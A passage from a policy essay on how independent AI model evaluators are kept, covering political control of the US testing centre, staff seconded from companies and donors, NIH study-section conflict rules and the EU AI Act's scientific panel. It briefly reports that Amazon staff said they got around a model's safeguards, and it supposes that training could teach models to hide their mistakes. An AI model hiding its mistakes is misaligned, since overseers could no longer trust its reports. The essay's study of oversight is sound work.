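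The renaming that followed probably matters less. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The previous renaming, in 2025, dropped the word "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role stayed more or less the same.

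### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. The officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A Commerce official said that six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

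An informal arrangement is harder to check than an official transfer. If a White House adviser asks an evaluator to soften a finding, there may be no rule on whether the evaluator must comply and no record of the request. Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Neither report describes anyone doing so.

The White House says poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. Other defenders of the move say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre had little influence when it was further from the White House. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which led Anthropic to switch both off for all customers. Transformer reports that the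 centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but that its results had little effect on the decision.

The British institute is also close to the country's leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than its US counterpart has. But AISI still publishes research, so outsiders can compare at least some of its findings with what ministers did.

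Reporting to a political office also exposes staff to its turnover. For several months, Cairncross had been able to decide whether the government's AI specialists could publish their work, but he lost his job in November. A person familiar with the decision said he lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Wall Street Journal report. He had spent much of his career at the Republican National Committee, and senators had questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience before they confirmed him.

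### Independence from companies and from politicians

A reviewer is independent of companies if she gains nothing from a favourable verdict and doesn't need the developer's permission to do her job. She is independent of politicians if they can't suppress her findings or dismiss her for them. The rules on shares, gifts and later employment address only independence from companies. The US centre's staff were subject to all of those rules, and its first director of 2026 had reportedly given up his stock, but the White House could still remove him within a week and stop his colleagues from publishing.

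Political control doesn't always favour the industry. Within a few months, the same administration asked AI companies to police themselves and forced one to withdraw its best models. Developers might expect a harsh or gentle review depending on whether they had quarrelled with the president or were on good terms with him. Either way, the public would have reason to doubt the verdict, however careful the testing.

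Companies can also influence a review through the politicians who oversee it. Page relays reports that the June export controls came after Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials that his team had got around Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also builds its own models. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. The centre's evaluators didn't make the decision, so influencing it didn't require offering them jobs or stock.

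OpenAI has publicly asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. A developer's support for its own reviewer could be a warning sign. But the Journal's report suggests that companies worry national security officials would be quicker to delay a release, so OpenAI may simply prefer a technical office it already knows.

There is a good argument for letting elected leaders decide what to do about a model. Whether its benefits justify its risks is partly a question of values, and voters can remove a president but not an evaluator. This doesn't require giving leaders control over the description of what the model can do. A government could separate the two tasks by requiring its technical staff to sign a written finding before ministers see it, and by publishing that finding, with dangerous details removed, alongside the decision.

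A law would make such arrangements harder to undo. No statute sets out the US centre's current duties. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write them into law and raise the centre's authorised funding to $20 million. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some legislators have discussed moving it to a different department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth.

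Neither change alone would protect a director from dismissal, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to stop a president from removing the head of an agency. A legal duty to publish might therefore protect the centre's work better than a fixed term for its director, because a new director would be bound by the same duty.

The British institute has no statute of its own either, and ministers changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025. The AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three, because the AI Act sets out the Commission's powers. But the Commission is also a political body and could choose not to use those powers.

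### What would keep staff

Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief to leave the US centre in about twelve months. Turnover among ordinary technical staff is harder to measure but could do more damage, because they are the ones who know how the tests work. Suppose a new evaluator needs six months to become fully useful. If evaluators stay for two years on average, the institute loses a quarter of their time to learning the job, compared with an eighth if they stay for four.

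Long-serving staff can also fall behind, because training methods change quickly. Someone who left a developer three years ago may not know what its researchers now do. Testing new models keeps evaluators familiar with how those models behave, but not necessarily with how the company made them. An institute can help staff stay current by giving them time for research and enough computing power to run their own experiments. It could also combine a permanent core, who maintain the tests, with specialists on terms of three or four years and a few people on loan from elsewhere.

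Better pay would help, and a small institute could afford it with a larger budget. Paying thirty researchers $195,000 each costs $5.9 million a year. Paying them $400,000 each would cost $12 million, which is more than the US centre's total current funding from Congress but only 12% of the $100 million in the Great American AI Act. Congress would also have to lift the salary ceiling. The government still couldn't match the developers' best offers, but it wouldn't need to, because some researchers will accept less money for work they think is important.

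Many of those researchers build their reputations on published work, so the halt in June took away part of what the centre could offer them. Job security matters more to someone who has to sell shares or move house to take the post. Transformer suggests that putting the centre's role into law might attract more talent by making it more stable. The next researcher the centre tries to hire from a developer will probably have heard what happened to Burns, and may reasonably ask to be guaranteed a period of salary if the government changes its mind.

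## Industry-funded fellows and staff on loan from AI companies

A government that can't match developers' salaries can borrow experts. A university, charity or company lends a researcher for a year or two and often keeps paying some or all of their salary. This brings in people who would not apply for a permanent post, but the lender helps decide who does public work and may employ that person again afterwards.

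### Who may lend staff and who pays them

The main US route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006) lists the employers that may lend staff to a federal agency: state, local and tribal governments, accredited universities, federally funded research centres, and certain nonprofits, such as those that mainly advise governments or do research for them. For-profit companies are not on the list, so OpenAI could not lend a researcher to the US testing centre under the IPA, although a university that receives money from OpenAI could.

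An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it by two more. The lending organization must have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days before the assignment. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, the agency can pay all, part or none of the cost. The U.S. Code treats borrowed staff as agency employees under the criminal conflict-of-interest laws, including section 208, regardless of who pays them.

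The lending employer can ask to end the assignment at any time, and the assignment ends automatically if the person leaves or loses their job there. A university under pressure from a developer could therefore withdraw a reviewer halfway through a case.

Companies can lend staff by other routes. Section 209 of title 18 bans federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, but it exempts special government employees, so companies can keep paying them in full. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) mentions a 1980s exchange programme in which companies nominated employees for one-year terms in government and paid them throughout. Such arrangements have drawn criticism. After a 2023 dispute over a Pentagon office, Common Dreams reported on a bill that would make special government employees recuse themselves from matters that might benefit anyone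 they had worked for in the previous four years.

In the UK, a secondee usually remains employed by the organisation that lends them, and the two organisations agree who pays the salary. Companies, universities and charities can all lend staff.

| Route | Who can supply the person | Who pays the salary | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | Governments, universities, some nonprofits, federal research centres | Agency, lender or both | Two years, plus two |
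| Special government employee | Anyone, including a company | Government or the outside employer | 130 days a year |
| US Tech Force | Partner companies, for staff on leave | Government, while company shares continue to vest | One to two years |
| Privately funded fellowship | A nonprofit or research institute | Donors, through that body | One to two years |
| UK secondment | Any employer | Whoever the agreement names | Set by the agreement |

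### A donor with investments in AI

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) does not let companies lend staff to the government, but a company can easily get around this by giving money to a nonprofit that is allowed to. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded government posts this way. His organisation Schmidt Futures describes itself as philanthropic but is legally a for-profit company, so it could not sponsor anyone directly. Instead, it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that placed fellows in government.

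In March 2022, Politico reported that this money had indirectly paid staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) (Winters, *Playing Both Sides*, 2022). The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, later counted at least 24 FAS fellows across the government in *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*. At least six worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy, and one worked on immigration policy and AI. Another worked for Schmidt Futures while at the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing.

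The best-documented placement is Marc Aidinoff's. He spent six weeks at OSTP as an FAS fellow and then became its acting chief of staff. In a letter demanding records from OSTP, Senator Charles Grassley (2023) cites an internal email from August 2021 stating that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff.

Schmidt's reported investments included Google, the AI companies Abacus.AI and SandboxAQ, and Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military. OSTP's lawyers were worried and urged one staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. The office's general counsel, Rachel Wallace, later filed a whistleblower complaint.

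Schmidt Futures' *Statement on Science Funding* (2022) replied that the organization was one of 20 contributors to a fund run by a neutral party and had no control over appointments. It added that OSTP had used pooled charitable money for over 25 years and made its own decisions. The email fits poorly with this account, since officials evidently knew which donor was paying for which person. But a donor can pay for someone the government has already chosen, and the email doesn't show that Schmidt picked him.

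The evidence that the money changed any policy is weak. The Tech Transparency Project points to overlaps between the fellows' areas of work and Schmidt's investments, but he had invested so widely that almost any technology post would overlap with one of them. In his letter, Grassley raises a possible conflict of interest but doesn't identify a decision that the money affected.

Section 208 offers little protection against this kind of tie, because it covers the interests of the fellows' employer, FAS, but not those of its donors. A fellow with no shares in one of Schmidt's companies could probably work on a contract for that company without violating Section 208. A review board would need its own rule covering donors' interests.

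### A donor with a view on AI policy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical backgrounds and pays for them to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as placements at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. The article attributes all of these placements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the Act's regulations cover federal agencies and don't list congressional offices. Fellows in Congress probably serve under the House's and Senate's own rules.

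Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. In 2023, the couple's other foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million, more than four times the $2.66 million it spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many support limits on selling advanced computer chips to China.

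Horizon's profiles describe one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls", and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff who might write AI laws.

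Horizon says it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows hold a range of views, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowships to influence specific policies. Fellows and hosts also choose each other, so an office that already wanted tighter controls on chips may have picked someone who knew the subject. Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had worked on the bill.

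Stretton's description fits Horizon less well than it would fit a company. A foundation that fears AI will often want stricter rules than developers do, even if its founder made his fortune in technology. The risk for a review board is that a donor with firm opinions will pay for many reviewers who share them, which could make the board too strict as easily as too lenient.

Horizon's fellows also have less reason than most secondees to please a company. In 2023 most earned a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot said that much higher pay might attract people who would not stay in government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. Some fellows came from large AI companies, though, so a board would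 still have to ask about any shares they hold.

### Employees who expect to go back

The US Tech Force borrows staff from companies that build AI. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, launched it in December 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported that it was recruiting more than 100 managers from over twenty companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as early-career engineers. Their job is to modernise the government's technology and help it use AI, not to review models, but a review board could borrow staff on the same terms.

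The managers take one to two years of unpaid leave and receive a federal salary, while shares their companies awarded them earlier continue to vest. OPM asked the Justice Department whether this broke section 209, and in March 2026 the department concluded that it generally did not.

The department looked for "an intentional, direct link" between the outside payment and the government work. It considered, among other things, whether the company does a lot of business with the agency, whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf, and whether employees on leave for other reasons get the same benefits. Shares awarded before the move, on the company's normal terms, looked to the department like a reward for past work. It advised companies to make any discretionary awards before deciding whom to nominate, because an award close to a nomination could look like payment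 for joining the government.

In the department's worked example, a company awards an employee shares in December 2024 that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. The employee spends 2026 working in government, and a third of the shares vest that year. If the award were worth an illustrative $600,000, the employee would receive $200,000 in company shares that year, slightly more than the usual ceiling on federal salaries.

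These shares vest only if the person remains employed by the company, so a developer that disliked a secondee's work could cancel any unvested shares by dismissing the secondee. It would hardly need to do so, because the secondee knows that managers at the company will decide their next role, pay and promotion.

The opinion depends on assumptions that would not hold for most AI reviewers. OPM told the department to assume that secondees would stay out of any matter affecting their company and would work on separate technology projects without making policy. The department also said it had not examined shares in start-ups, so the opinion gives less guidance on staff from a private AI developer.

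Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that he would not have let someone who owned AI stock advise the government on AI. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government, after pushing out thousands of its own technologists, was bringing in people who might still be loyal to a company. Both spoke before the managers had started work, so they based their criticism on incentives rather than on any secondee's decisions.

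OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), argues in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone the government would want from industry has unvested shares, and that asking them to give up those shares would be unworkable. He also told Fortune (2026) that OPM would set up safeguards, such as keeping industry recruits out of purchasing decisions. His argument is reasonable for someone who repairs a payments system, work that is unlikely to affect Nvidia's share price, but much weaker for someone who helps decide whether a developer may release its main product.

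Tech Force also creates a conflict of interest for members who have no employer to return to. According to OPM, its second group of partner companies, which included Scale AI and Cognition AI, agreed to help create paths into the private sector for people who finish the programme. An engineer who hopes to work for one of these companies may be reluctant to criticise it.

The officials who run such a scheme can have conflicts of interest too. NOTUS (2026) reported that Kupor had promoted the partnership with Robinhood, a financial services company, while he had a large financial interest in the company, and that he sold more than $1 million of its shares in June 2026. CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate (*OPM IG Complaint re Scott Kupor financial conflict of interest*, 2026). The complaint does not establish wrongdoing, but a review board that borrows staff should check the finances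 of whoever chooses the companies that lend them.

### A company that pays for other people's staff

A company can also pay for experts it doesn't employ. In July 2025, Meta gave $1 million (about £739,000) to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, to place AI specialists in government for 12 months. This would pay for ten fellows at $100,000 each. One of those selected, Shan Luo, is an academic at King's College London. The institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) suggested projects such as AI assistants that process sensitive documents entirely on government systems, and planning tools trained on UK law.

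The fellows were to use open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The UK government's announcement, *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, gave Meta's Llama as an example. UKTN (2025) pointed out that Meta champions this kind of model. Meta (2025) had already argued that open models let the government develop its own tools without depending on closed systems from overseas. This is partly true, because a company can't switch off a model that runs on the government's own computers. It is also a good argument for choosing Meta's models over those of rivals that sold only access.

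Meta could benefit even if none of the fellows were biased, because the scheme's designers had chosen open models before anyone applied. Ministers may have preferred open models anyway. If a company funded a review board's fellows in the same way, it could influence which risks they studied without trying to affect any verdict. Meta's funding would be a more obvious problem if its fellows helped decide whether developers may release powerful models for anyone to download.

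### Limits for a review board

Staff on loan to a review board should not work on cases that involve their home employer or its direct rivals. In frontier AI, this rule excludes staff from AI companies from most cases, because a decision about one leading model affects the companies that compete with it. Someone on leave from OpenAI, for example, could not review a model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They could still write test software, teach permanent staff how developers train models, or help the board protect its computers. Staff from universities and nonprofits could do more, if the board also checked who funds their employers.

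Having several donors is not enough to make funding independent. FAS had about 20 contributors, and officials still linked one fellow to one donor. A better fund would collect all the money before choosing fellows, give donors no say in the choice, and not tell officials or fellows which donor paid for which post. It could also limit each donor to a fifth of the total. The exact share is a judgement, but this limit would have prevented one couple from covering all of Horizon's costs.

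Pooling does not remove the conflict of interest created by a secondee's shares. Early vesting would let the secondee sell them before starting, and the company could no longer take them back. The Justice Department has approved an agreement that let a federal employee's shares in a former company vest early. One reason for the approval was that the company had made similar agreements with other former employees, who needed them to comply with accounting rules or to divide property in a divorce.

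The board should publish every placement, including the person's home employer, duties and recusals, and the original source of the salary. The government often lacks basic figures on these placements. GAO found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the IPA, and Grassley had to write to OSTP for a list of its borrowed staff. Winters reports that the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure when he joined a national commission on AI. A board could publish the relevant ties without printing a secondee's full finances. The IPA already requires a written agreement for each assignment, and that agreement would be a good place to record those ties.

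A person on leave from a developer is still its employee, so they should advise without a vote. A permanent staff member should be able to check the advice and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, denying the person on leave a vote will make little difference. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent expertise of its own.

The knowledge secondees take back to their companies is the hardest thing to control. A researcher who has seen why a rival's safeguard failed will still know it after returning to work, and the company may benefit even if nobody asks about it. The safest course is never to give secondees access to other developers' files. They will still learn how the board tests models and where it tends to look for problems, so they should agree not to share this and to stay out of their company's dealings with the board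 for at least a year. The company should sign the agreement too, because it will decide what work they do when they return.

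## Rotating panels of academics

Professors who review for a government a few weeks a year usually have no AI company to go back to, so they avoid the main conflict of interest of staff on loan. Research funders have for decades appointed working scientists to panels for fixed terms and then replaced them, so that nobody judges the same colleagues for long. The best-known example is the NIH study section, the kind of panel whose decisions Li analysed. Since June 2026 the European Union has had a panel of outside experts, most of them academics, for general-purpose AI.

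### How a study section reaches a score

A salaried NIH scientist, called the scientific review officer, runs each study section but does not score applications. A typical round goes as follows:

1. The officer recruits scientists with a record of grants and publications in the section's field. Regular members usually serve for four years and meet three times a year, and their terms end in different years. The officer adds temporary members for a single meeting when an application needs knowledge that the regulars lack. Federal employees may fill at most a quarter of the seats, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017).
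2. Members see who has applied and declare their conflicts.
3. The officer assigns each application to at least three members without a conflict.
4. Those members write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), usually about a week before the meeting.
5. The section normally sets aside the weaker half of the applications without discussion, although any member can ask to discuss one of them.
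6. Before each discussion, members with a conflict leave the room or the video call. The assigned reviewers explain their scores, the others question them, and the assigned reviewers then announce any changes.
7. Every remaining member scores the application privately. The officer averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 2.3 becomes 23.

Most members vote on work that only three of the panel have studied closely. A conflict of interest among those three does the most damage, and the non-voting officer who chooses them has more influence than the role suggests. An AI board could copy the early written scores with little effort, which would record what each reviewer thought before hearing a senior colleague or the developer's presentation.

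### The NIH conflict rules

The rules for outside reviewers are in Part 52h of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). They distinguish a real conflict of interest, which is likely to bias the reviewer, from an appearance of conflict, which would make a reasonable person question the reviewer's impartiality. Reviewers with a real conflict on an application must recuse themselves from reviewing it.

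A reviewer has a real conflict of interest under the regulation if they work for the applicant's institution, even part-time, or are negotiating for a job there. NIH's director can make an exception for parts of a large organisation that are independent enough of each other, such as separate campuses of a state university.

The rules also cover the interests of a reviewer's professional associates, meaning colleagues, mentors and students the reviewer works with now or has worked with in the past three years. A professor may therefore have to withdraw if one of their recent doctoral students has a stake in an application.

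Any direct financial benefit from the application, however small, creates a conflict. For other income from the applicant or the institution, and for shares, the limit is $10,000 a year. Agres's *NIH revises conflict rules* reported in January 2004 that NIH had just raised this limit from $5,000. Inflation has since made it stricter in real terms.

### What happens in a small field

In a specialised field, the three-year rule can disqualify almost everyone who understands an application. NIH has several ways around this.

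The officer can set up a special emphasis panel, a temporary group for one meeting or one set of applications. NIH also uses these panels when a regular member applies for a grant, because it assumes that people who meet regularly can't be objective about one another. A temporary panel lets the officer choose reviewers to avoid known conflicts, but its members have no shared sense of what a score of 3 means, and they disband before they learn whether their judgements were sound.

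Foreign reviewers may have fewer ties to American applicants, but that would help less in frontier AI, where researchers in London, Zurich and San Francisco often write papers together and move between the same companies. Reviewers from related fields are easier to find. A computer security specialist could judge whether a developer has protected its model weights (the model's learned numbers), and a statistician could spot a test with too few trials. Neither would necessarily know whether the developer's training method tends to teach models to hide their mistakes. Li found that panels judged quality better when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area, which suggests that relying on reviewers from related fields would make judgments less accurate.

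NIH's director can waive a real conflict if there is no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict is not serious enough to affect the integrity of that advice. An AI board would probably need such waivers more often. It should record the reason for each one, so that exceptions meant for rare specialists don't become the normal way to fill seats.

The board would also have to decide what counts as working together. The NIH definition refers to conducting research or other significant professional activities with someone. AI papers can have dozens of authors, some of whom have never spoken to one another, so a ban on all coauthors would exclude many reviewers for little benefit. A better test would be whether two people planned, carried out or wrote up part of the work together.

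### Changes at NIH in 2025 and 2026

For most research grant applications due since January 2025, NIH reviewers score the importance of the project and the rigour of its methods. They no longer give numerical scores for the scientist and the institution, and say only whether the applicant's expertise and resources are sufficient. NIH wanted to stop ordinary proposals from scoring higher because they came from well-known scientists or institutions. An AI board faces the same risk of bias with a developer known for its safety research, and could likewise score the safeguards without scoring the company.

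In March 2025 NIH announced that it would move all first-stage review into its Center for Scientific Review, which already handled most applications. Later changes affected how much a panel's score counts. An executive order in August required federal agencies to have senior political appointees review grants and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advice. From 2026 NIH also told its institutes to stop relying on paylines, the cut-off scores above which they normally did not fund an application.

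Study section scores had always been advisory, but a payline made it obvious when officials departed from them. Without one, officials can pass over a well-scored project more quietly. They may sometimes have good reasons, since ranking by score can miss gaps in a research programme. Likewise, having independent reviewers on an AI board wouldn't guarantee an independent decision. Panels can also stop meeting, as many at NIH did during a freeze on communications in early 2025 and again during that autumn's government shutdown.

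### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to help the AI Office enforce its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU member states, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of those countries should have between one and three members, if it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the necessary subjects.

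The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one listed area, such as testing models, cyberattacks, biological risks or measuring the computing power used in training. While they apply and serve, they may not work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. The regulation limits this to ties that "could affect their independence", but the call leaves out that qualification. Without it, the rule could exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, because they have a contract with an AI provider.

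A former employee can join, but candidates must declare jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, decision-making roles and research support from the past five years. They must also declare any current holding in a company with an interest in the field if it is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes. Someone with €9,000 in each of five developers could leave all €45,000 off that part of the form. Unlike the American rules on equity, the form treats listed and private shares the same.

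When a candidate declares an interest, the European Commission decides whether it amounts to a conflict. If it does, the Commission can reject the candidate or exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations but asks search engines not to list them, so a web search for a professor's name may not turn up their declaration.

The EU and NIH rules treat several ties differently:

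| Tie | NIH study section | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Current job with an organisation under review | Member leaves that case | No seat while working for any AI provider |
| Negotiating for a job there | Member leaves that case | Member must report upcoming activities |
| Former job there | No automatic bar, but recent collaboration counts | Member declares it for five years |
| Recent student or collaborator with a stake | Can create a conflict for three years | Form asks only about "other elements" that could undermine independence |
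| Money or shares | Over $10,000 a year, or any direct benefit from the application | Member declares holdings over €10,000 |

The NIH rules cover ties to a particular applicant, while the EU form covers ties across the whole field. The EU form reveals ties to the applicant's rivals, which matter a great deal in AI. The NIH procedure works better on the day of a decision, because every member has to say whether they can take part in that case. A board could use the EU form when it appoints members and the NIH procedure at each meeting.

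### What the panel can do

The panel advises the AI Office, which decides whether to act. Members can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that they suspect poses a risk across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model, or classify it as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert and may close it without taking measures.

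An alert needs the support of a majority of members, or 31 of 60. On a literal reading, recusals don't lower that number. If conflicts kept ten members out of a case, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50, or 62%. Where industry ties are common, a strict recusal policy could make the panel slower to issue an alert. A board can avoid this by requiring a majority of only the members allowed to vote.

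For most tasks, the European Commission can appoint a lead member (the rapporteur) and two contributors, about as many people as NIH assigns to an application. If a third of the panel agrees, a rapporteur can ask the AI Office to request information from a developer, but the Office decides whether to do so. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has asked for. Members appear to be unpaid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, although issuing these alerts is the panel's most independent power.

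The Commission also chooses the panel's chair from its members, on the panel's recommendation, and can dismiss members who break the rules. Commission staff provide the secretariat and manage members' conflicts of interest. Article 68 of the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, but an official who dislikes a professor's views could still give the interesting tasks to someone else.

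### Who the Commission appointed

The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, mentioned hundreds of applicants, while a Czech university spokesman quoted in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci* put the number above 1,000.

Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament and was giving his personal view, had criticised the national quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have a suitable expert available, and wanted specialists who had tested frontier models independently of the companies. The final list suggests that the Commission partly met both aims. Every EU country has a member, but Liechtenstein has none. Eleven members come from outside the EU and its three partner countries, one fewer than the maximum.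 They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI within the five years that members must declare.

Most members work in academia, according to the European Commission, but some come from outside organisations that test frontier models. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has an assessment agreement with OpenAI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. The ban on contracts applies to the individual expert, so it may not cover an agreement that their employer has signed. A strict reading would have deprived the panel of some of its most relevant experience. Recusing such members from cases about their organisations' clients seems better.

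Many members also know one another. Ten of the 60 belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members belong to one centre at the University of Cambridge, and two more used to. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced three members, and both Czech members work in the same faculty in Ostrava. These ties make it more likely that several members would overlook the same thing, and they would matter if the panel had to choose between testing methods and one member had designed one of them. They don't give anyone a reason to favour a developer.

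### How independent academics are

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that AI companies had spent years capturing academia to influence regulators. It urged the Commission to appoint nobody with a conflict of interest, since in its view such conflicts can't be managed. Zenner, by contrast, thought that industry ties need not be a problem if enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial.

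The evidence on funding supports ICCL's worry. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, whose work the letter cites, examined AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received support from large technology companies. The study is several years old and covers only elite departments, so it doesn't show how many European academics have such ties today. A grant from Google also doesn't show that a professor would review Google leniently, let alone OpenAI.

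Some professors work for a university and a company at the same time. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for about ten years. A university web page may list only the academic post, so a board should ask who else employs a candidate. The EU rule handles this case well by excluding anyone who currently works for a provider, whatever their main job.

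Developers also give researchers free computing. OpenAI has offered outside researchers up to $1,000 of free use of its models, well under NIH's $10,000 limit. Larger gifts of computing time can make experiments possible that a laboratory could not otherwise do. The EU form covers these gifts by asking about "non-monetary support", including support for the candidate's research institution, but almost anyone at a big university could answer yes. As with outside evaluators, a board would learn more by asking what work would stop if a developer withdrew its help.

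Professors also want their students to find good jobs. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. At the 2020 rate, a professor with five students would expect three or four of them to take industry jobs. Most of those jobs are not at frontier developers, and a company desperate for talent would be foolish to reject a good student over a supervisor's vote. The professor may still worry that her vote could hurt her students' chances. Selling her shares would not remove this conflict, and the NIH's three-year rule covers only students who already have a stake in the case.

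In its letter, ICCL describes academia as so compromised by conflicts of interest that the Commission couldn't manage them, yet expects the Commission to have little trouble finding an excellent panel free of conflicts. Both could be true if Europe has many good AI researchers whom companies have never funded, but few of them are likely to have tested an unreleased model. ICCL suggests moving experts with conflicts to the AI Act's separate advisory forum, where the Commission could hear from them without giving them a seat on the panel.

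The letter also describes a legal risk that applies even when a conflicted expert gives honest advice. Citing a March 2024 European court judgment in a dispute over a medicine, ICCL warns that developers could successfully challenge decisions that rest on a panel that isn't objectively impartial. A developer could use a reviewer's tie to a rival to overturn a restriction that the evidence justified. This is a strong reason to enforce recusals carefully, but it doesn't require excluding everyone who has ever had a company grant.

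Publishing members' interests at least lets outsiders argue about particular cases. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the United Nations' 40-member AI panel for naming its funders without giving amounts and for not publishing declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. The EU panel does better on declarations, though its rules don't require members to say how much a company has given them.

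### What rotation gains and costs

Rotation limits how long one person's friendships or opinions can influence a board. It also spreads the work and gives developers less reason to cultivate a reviewer, who will leave soon. But rotation needs a steady supply of new people. A board with 12 technical members on staggered four-year terms, with no reappointments, would need about 40 people over ten years. Each departing member also leaves knowing developers' secrets and is then free to work for a developer.

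Staggered terms help a study section retain what its members have learned, because only about a quarter of its regular members leave each year. The EU panel's members all started together, so their first terms will all end in June 2028. The Commission can renew them, ideally some for one more year and others for two. Permanent staff can keep the records, but they may not remember why a panel distrusted a developer's explanation.

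Academic panels are also slow. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and took almost a year to appoint members. They first met in person on 23 November 2026 and were still deciding the scope of their initial work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then, nearly a quarter of their term had passed. If a board met three times a year, as a study section does, a developer would wait two months on average for the next meeting, far longer than the notice outside testers usually get before a release.

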